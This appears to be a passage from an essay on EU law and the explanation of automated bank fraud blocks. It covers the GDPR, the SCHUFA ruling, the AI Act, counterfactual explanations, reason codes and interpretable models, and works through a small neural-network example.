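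An earlier judgment, from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA limits how far a company can avoid the rules by separating the scoring from the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under this ruling producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with somebody. The same reasoning seems to apply when a bank buys its fraud scores from another company and nearly always follows them. It is less clear how the ruling applies if the bank runs the network itself and its own staff make the final decision.

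It is harder to say whether the effect is significant enough. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In CK's case, the CJEU assumed that the rules applied and did not discuss whether losing a 10-euro phone contract was serious enough, so the case only weakly supports the view that small amounts are sufficient.

A payment delayed two minutes until the customer confirms it by text message probably would not qualify, but a block that leaves her unable to pay her rent might. In the hand-worked network, one block can also lead to others. If the bank leaves blocked payments out of her history, the network scores her next payment together with the same four earlier ones, which alone produce a score of at least 1.5. It would therefore block every further payment, whatever the amount and whichever phone she used, until somebody intervened. A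 court that considered only the first block would underestimate the effect on her.

The preamble also mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. Such a law would permit the automatic block, but it probably wouldn't remove the duty to explain, because Article 15(1)(h) covers automated decisions in general, not only forbidden ones.

Even if the block falls outside these rules, the customer can ask to see the personal data that the bank holds about her. The CJEU has held that such data includes a credit profile that a company generates itself, so a bank might also have to disclose a fraud score attached to her name, subject to the rights of others. If the network had mistakenly recorded her old phone as a new one, she could discover the error from this data without any explanation of the network.

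The EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015 also requires a bank that refuses to carry out a payment order to tell the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct factual mistakes, unless other laws forbid it. When a bank blocks the card itself, it may withhold the reasons if disclosing them would compromise security. This exception suits fraud detection better than any ground for secrecy in CK's case, where the company had only its business interests to protect.

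### Fraud detection under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a separate right to explanation. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the system's use must be listed as high-risk in Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law with its latest amendments.

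The list includes systems that assess whether people are creditworthy, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". CK's credit score would therefore fall under the AI Act, but Article 86 would add little because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Our customer could make better use of Article 86, since their rights under the GDPR are less certain, but the exception for fraud detection excludes them.

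On 19 May 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on how to apply the list, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exception for fraud applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main intended use. Such a system stays off the list even when a bank later uses its output to assess creditworthiness. A customer with a high fraud score could therefore have trouble getting a loan because of a system that Article 86 doesn't cover.

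The draft deals mainly with fraud in credit applications, such as forged income statements. The exception doesn't cover anti-money-laundering systems, but they aren't on the list anyway unless they also assess creditworthiness. The European Commission counts payment services among the services people need to participate fully in society, but a system that blocks payments isn't on the list for that reason alone.

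The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In Osborne Clarke's version of the text, the postponed parts don't include Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they do include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027, though this makes no difference for a blocked payment.

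### Several true answers

Eight years before the judgment, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed much the same kind of answer as the judges did. In its typical example, a bank tells a rejected applicant how much higher her income would have had to be to get the loan. Wachter and her colleagues doubted at the time that the GDPR gave people a right to have single decisions explained, but they argued that such statements would still help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and that companies could provide them without revealing how their models work.

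To find a counterfactual explanation, they search for changed inputs x′ that make

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. Here x stands for the actual inputs, f(x′) is the score for the changed ones and y′ is the score that the person needed. The first term penalises missing that score, and the search increases λ until the miss is small enough. The second term, d, measures how far the new inputs are from the actual ones. It adds up the changes after dividing each by how much that input typically varies among people, so that a thousand euros of income and a year of age become comparable.

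For the hand-worked network, the bank could truthfully complete the sentence "The fifth payment would have gone through if…" in any of these ways:

| If… | Score | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| the fourth payment had come from your usual phone | −0.5 | let the owner pay in between |
| the third and fifth had come from your usual phone | −0.5 | let the owner pay in between |
| the third and fifth had each been 2.5 times your usual amount | 0 | avoid sudden jumps |
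| the second had been 2.5 times and the fourth 3.5 times your usual amount | 0 | increase the amounts gradually |

The two statements about amounts both involve a total change of four times her usual payment, a decrease in the third row and an increase in the fourth. No smaller change in the amounts alone would be enough, because the rise from the second payment to the third has to shrink by 1.5 times her usual payment and the rise from the fourth to the fifth by 2.5 times.

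The software reports the phone if it counts using another phone for one payment as a smaller change than four times her usual amount, and otherwise it reports the amounts. The formula can't make this comparison because it divides by each input's typical variation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell measure by the median distance from the median. The flag for a new phone is 0 for most payments, so its typical variation is zero. An employee therefore has to choose a weight, which determines what the bank tells the customer.

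Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help here. But the bank would still choose which ones to send, and it could leave out those that embarrass it. If its model relies on age, as Feedzai's did, an older customer's payment might have gone through if she had been 20 years younger. Knowing this would give her a much better case against the bank, but the bank could instead send her a true letter that mentions only her phone.

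How useful the statements are depends on what she wants to do. If the fourth payment came from her old phone, she can dispute the flag, and correcting it would lift the block. If all the data are right, she learns which patterns raised suspicion but still has to show that the payment was honest. She can't change her earlier payments, so a correct statement about them may be useless as advice. If the bank keeps blocked payments in the history, the network will also block her next three payments, even small ones from her old phone, because the fourth and fifth payments will still be side by side in the history.

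### What the bank gives away

A thief can learn from the same letter as the customer, and may gain more from it. If a thief has taken over an account, the letter could tell him that payments from a new phone are safe as long as each rises by no more than 1.5 times the usual amount. He can then make payments of 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 7 times the usual amount, for a total of 19 times that amount. None exceeds the threshold, because filter J contributes 0.5 each time and the score is 0.5 + 3 − 3.5 = 0. If he had started with a payment of 5 times the usual amount, the bank would have blocked his second payment from the new phone, even an ordinary one.

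A thief can learn more than one letter reveals by opening several accounts, triggering blocks and collecting the explanations. If each letter gave precise numbers, he could quickly work out the threshold. Increasing his payments gradually may then help him avoid a block, but the payments are still fraudulent. This is less of a problem in credit scoring, because an applicant who raises her income in response to an explanation really has become a better risk.

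The bank could describe the pattern without the numbers: "We blocked the payment because the amounts rose suddenly while several payments in a row came from a new phone. Neither would have been enough by itself." For the hand-worked network, this explanation is true of our customer's payment. It covers both the amounts and the phones, unlike the counterfactual about the fourth payment, and it gives a thief only a general idea he probably already had. It probably also comes closer to the "procedure and principles actually applied" than any single row of the table. But the bank can write such a letter only if it knows that the network responds to this pattern, and for larger networks the bank often doesn't know.

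### Reason codes

Commercial fraud systems usually supply shorter explanations. FICO, an American company whose Falcon system has scored card payments with neural networks since the early 1990s, describes reason codes as standard phrases that accompany a score and name the factors that contributed most to it. FICO says the codes make a network's score explainable and help analysts decide where to start investigating, but the company's own account isn't independent evidence that the codes are accurate.

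Our customer might receive the codes "unusual amount" and "new device". Both would be correct, and neither would help a thief much. But she couldn't learn from such codes whether one factor was enough for the block, which payments they refer to, or what would have changed the decision. The large fifth amount would probably produce a code even though paying less would not have prevented the block.

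Reason codes would therefore be a risky answer for a bank that has to meet the judgment's standard. The code "unusual amount" is hardly more informative than the "equal weighting" that Dun & Bradstreet offered CK, which the Austrian federal court found insufficient. The code is more useful to an analyst at the bank than to a customer, because the analyst can look up the payment history behind it.

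### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that banks and courts shouldn't get into this position. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues for models that a person can read, such as short lists of rules or tables of points. If a separate explanation agreed with the model in every case, she reasons, the explanation could replace the model. If it doesn't always agree, it is wrong for some people, and nobody can tell in advance which people those are.

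The hand-worked network supports her argument. Its exact formula for our customer's payment is wrong about some changes to the customer's history, but the rule about rises of 4.5 and 1.5 always agrees with the network, so the bank could replace the network with the rule and lose nothing.

Rudin's main example is a competition that FICO organised in 2018 with Google and several universities. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted, from the credit records of thousands of people, whether they would repay a loan secured on their homes, and then explain how it worked. Rudin and Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that her team found deep neural networks and simple statistical models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The team therefore submitted a model that people could read, which combined ten small scores on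 different parts of a credit record into one.

This is good evidence about that dataset, but fraud detection differs from it in two ways. The credit data had one row of summaries per person, such as the number of late payments, so experts had already done much of the work that a network might otherwise do. A payment history is a sequence, and in an account takeover much of the information is in the order of events. Criminals also adapt to a readable rule as soon as they discover it, whereas people who repay late aren't trying to imitate those who repay on time.

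Defenders of sequence models reply that these models catch more fraud. In the live test by Han and colleagues, a transformer-based model did much better than boosted trees, which partly supports this claim. But the test included no plain CNN or RNN, and boosted trees aren't readable either, since a person would have to follow hundreds of trees at once. The test therefore doesn't measure what a bank would lose by replacing a recurrent network with a good readable model. Fixed rules like those Nesvijevskaia and colleagues criticised are also a weak comparison, because staff adjust them by hand, while Rudin recommends fitting readable models to data.

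Even a small loss of accuracy would affect many honest customers. Suppose that one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. Among a million payments, a network as accurate as Feedzai's would catch 799 of the 1,000 frauds and stop about 8,900 honest payments, or 11 for every fraud caught. A readable model that caught the same frauds with a false alarm rate of 1.2% instead of 0.89% would give customers better explanations, but it would stop about 3,100 more honest payments.

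In a fair test, the network and the readable model would use the same payment histories, and fraud experts would design the readable model's inputs, such as "largest rise in amount while using a new phone". The bank could then compare the two models' performance at the same rate of false alarms. If the difference were as small as in the credit competition, the bank would have little reason to keep a network whose decisions it struggles to explain.
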